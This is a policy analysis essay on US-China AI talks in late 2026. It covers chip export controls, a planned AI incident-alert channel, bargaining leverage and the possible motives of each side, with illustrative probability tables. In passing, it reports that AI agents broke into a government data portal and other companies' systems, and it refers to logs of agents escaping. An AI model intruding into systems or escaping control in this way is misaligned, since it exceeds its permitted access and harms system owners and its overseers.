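On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Data centres outside China now need an American licence to rent computing power from American chips to Chinese companies, as HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) explains. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need special permission, except for American companies.

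The same day, China's foreign ministry criticised a declaration by the United States and nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. It objected to exclusive "small circles" in AI, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026).

The summit was still friendly. Xi met Trump at the airport, and Global Times (2026) reports that he called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", although he had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

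Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Being "involved" could mean approving each strike or only approving a whole operation, which would leave far more to the machine.

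The table separates what both governments have said from what only one has announced.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, with a round in November | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Faster work on military crisis communication | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use the term | China "respects" the American wording |
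| "Joint guardrails" | Trump says he and Xi agreed on them | The two should communicate more about safety risks |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | AI should stay under human control |

Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. China may have agreed to such limits in private and left them out, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a commitment. Either way, China could later deny having promised anything beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

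UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Trade relations worsened around the same time. Within a week of Trump's return, Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to raise it to 40 per cent if trade talks failed. Beijing announced export controls on some walking robots, effective 29 December, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

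Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they will reportedly discuss AI regulation, among other subjects. The trade truce expires less than four weeks later.

### What an alert would tell the other side

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but its design is still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

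The strongest argument for the channel is that a government may mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would reassure the other if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems.

Suppose a government finds foreign AI agents in its power grid and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a deliberate attack. If the other side then sends an alert saying it was an accident, the alert is more reassuring if that side usually reports real accidents and an attacker would rarely send a false alert as cover.

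| Accidents that the other side reports | Attacks that it disguises as accidents | Chance of an attack after an alert | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| 80% | 60% | 24% | 46% |

In the first row, the channel works well, but silence makes a government look guilty, even if its own laboratory never told it about the accident. In the second row, governments often don't hear about accidents, so neither an alert nor silence means much. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. The calculation suggests he is right to put this first.

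The third row shows how feigned interest could ruin the channel. An attacker that joined it to send false alerts would make honest ones harder to believe. Including technical evidence, such as logs of how the agents escaped, would make an alert more credible, but a government may not want to reveal how its companies' systems work. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

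### Who has leverage

Bessent's explanation for why the United States could talk is plausible, though limited. A government that believes it is ahead can expect favourable terms and has less reason to fear that talks will expose a weakness. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve discussions.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation. They said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

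American interest should fade as the gap narrows if Bessent is right, and grow if the Chinese commentators are. Between May and September, American officials accused Chinese companies of closing the gap by copying American models, and the United States moved from a vague protocol to a specific proposal. This slightly favors the Chinese commentators' explanation. But OpenAI's agents also broke into other companies' systems that summer, which would have made alerts more attractive whichever country was ahead.

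In Gan's model, boasting about a lead can also make a pause harder to sustain. Boasting may not persuade China to settle for second place, either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, Chinese leaders have reason to delay accepting any limit that would lock them into second place.

The United States' main source of leverage is computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the November rules cut off both sources, Chinese chips did not fill the gap, and computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model,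 China would be set back by a little over four months, which would be a serious loss in a close race but not a decisive one.

Permission to buy older chips is a weaker incentive. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China is building its own. If the United States wanted to trade access to chips for Chinese restraint, it would probably have to offer the rented computing power that it has just restricted.

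Washington probably did not tighten the rules to trade them away. Trump has tied its tariff proposal to trade talks by saying what will happen if they fail. By contrast, he said the day after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's departments helped to draft the rules. The official in charge of the AI dialogue was therefore also responsible for part of the policy that China most wanted to discuss.

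The timing also has a domestic explanation. The rules followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections, which strengthened the officials who wanted tighter controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, by contrast, has favoured selling American chips to China. A rule that comes out of a dispute between factions can put pressure on Beijing even if nobody planned it as a bargaining move.

China's leverage comes from minerals. It controls supplies of rare earths and can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for products from chips to military equipment. Its suspension of a ban on exporting those three was due to end in late November. China could have retaliated against the chip rules by letting the suspension lapse, but it extended it on 24 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was showing patience and had "many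 options".

Washington says China has still not kept its promise to ease rare-earth supplies to American companies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Such partial compliance may be useful to China because it maintains the threat of restricting supplies without ending the truce.

### Tying safety to trade

The governments have formally kept AI safety and chip controls separate, but the same officials handle both. Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue, and China's Commerce Ministry said that its first round took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments can therefore easily trade a concession on one subject for a concession on the other.

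The case for trading concessions is strongest when a safety measure would harm one side. Suppose inspections of Chinese laboratories would benefit the United States by 6 units and harm China by 3 through lost secrets, while looser chip controls would benefit China by 5 and harm the United States by 2. Each government would refuse the other's request if it got nothing in return. If they agree to both, the United States gains a net 4 units and China gains a net 2. It is hard to see why China would admit inspectors without an exchange of this kind.

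The trade mechanism also gives the AI dialogue a regular place on senior officials' calendars. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that starting with easier subjects such as farm trade could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Linkage does more harm when both sides already want the safety measure. Suppose an incident channel is worth 3 units to each government, and a trade deal is worth 5 but has only a 50 per cent chance of success. If they negotiate the two separately, each can expect 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 units. If they link them, each gets 8 units if the package succeeds and nothing if it fails. Linkage is therefore worthwhile only if adding the channel raises the trade deal's chance of success from 50 per cent to at least 69 per cent.

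A hotline is also most useful when relations are bad. If the AI channel depended on the truce, the two countries might lose it just as a trade war made them more suspicious of each other.

In November, the new chip rules angered Beijing, yet Xi still called for more communication about AI safety three days later, which is mildly encouraging. Either chips and AI safety are less closely tied than the use of the same negotiators suggests, or China judged that dropping the talks would bring it no relief. It would be better to give the channel its own technical staff, keep it running whatever happens to tariffs, and save chips for bargaining over inspections or limits, because supplying chips for China to use freely would make it better able to race.

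### Four readings of the motives

China may be talking about safety to get relief from chip controls or to gain time to catch up. Accounts of the Geneva talks support this reading, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in November that China "needs to stop this spiral" of controls. But China agreed to the incident channel in September when chips were not on the agenda, so relief was not a condition for that agreement.

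Buying time is a weaker explanation, because neither country has held back its AI development during the talks. China could still hope to delay further controls, but it failed to do so in November. It may also not want to wait. China's own chips should improve with time, but Democrats take control of Congress in January and have signalled that they will press for stricter controls. That gives Beijing a reason to settle some matters with Trump first.

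Sullivan said that Chinese officials, for their part, assume American proposals are a trap, which would mean the United States is using talk of safety to keep its lead. American policy as a whole gives them grounds for suspicion. Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, has also urged Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. A Chinese official who calls such warnings fear-mongering may believe it, or may be feigning reluctance so that China doesn't end up second. But the terms of the September agreement don't fit the theory of a trap, because an alert channel doesn't hold China back.

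Both governments may also sincerely fear accidents and misuse. The best evidence is the American change of course after Mythos, because the administration had little to gain publicly from reversing itself. Growing technology outages at home had also led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director by November. A leader can fear hacking without wanting to slow AI development, so Trump could sincerely want alerts while telling companies to keep going. Xi could likewise be sincere, though he has called for human control of AI without endorsing pacing its development.

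Finally, both leaders may be performing for other audiences. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027. China also wants to look like the responsible power to the countries that joined its AI partnerships. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut the G20's agenda to make room for the two leaders. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the leaders' friendliest of the year but warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

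| Conduct | What it seems to support | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China raised export controls in Geneva | China wants relief | It thought the controls were the greater danger |
| The United States revived the hotline after Mythos | Fear of misuse | It wanted to talk while it was ahead |
| The United States tightened controls before Shenzhen | It wants to lock in its lead | Hawkish officials gained influence at home |
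| China held off retaliating afterwards | It values the talks | It expects Trump to restrain his own agencies |
| A vice-premier and a cabinet secretary led the talks | Both sides are serious | Both mainly want to protect the trade truce |
| Trump announced guardrails without a text | He was performing | Officials may still be drafting one |

The negotiators' seniority is evidence against simple stalling. In Glozman and colleagues' experiment, some stallers sent representatives who had no power to sign, whereas Bessent and He plainly have authority. Their seniority is weaker evidence of interest in safety, because their expertise is in economics and engineers will be needed to work out the details of the channel.

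Public silence about the channel is also only weak evidence of feigned interest. Suppose 60 per cent of sincere governments, and 90 per cent of those feigning interest, would have announced no staff or thresholds seven weeks after agreeing to a hotline. An observer who began with a 50 per cent chance that a government was sincere should then lower it only to 40 per cent. Governments also have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, since an attacker could learn from a published threshold how much it could do without setting off an alert.

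Most of the commitments made so far require so little that a government could have signed all of them whether it wanted relief, a permanent lead, protection from accidents or good publicity. Outsiders can't check the statements on nuclear weapons and military decisions, and a dialogue shows only that people met. The incident channel is easier to test because either side could propose a drill and see whether a qualified official answered.

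A stronger test would be a law requiring companies to report serious incidents to their government, which would impose a burden at home before it brought any diplomatic benefit. The strongest test would be an alert from one government about an accident that the other had not yet noticed. The sender would embarrass one of its own laboratories and might reveal a weakness, which a government interested only in appearances would avoid. But observers might not learn of the alert for years, since both governments would have good reason to keep it secret.
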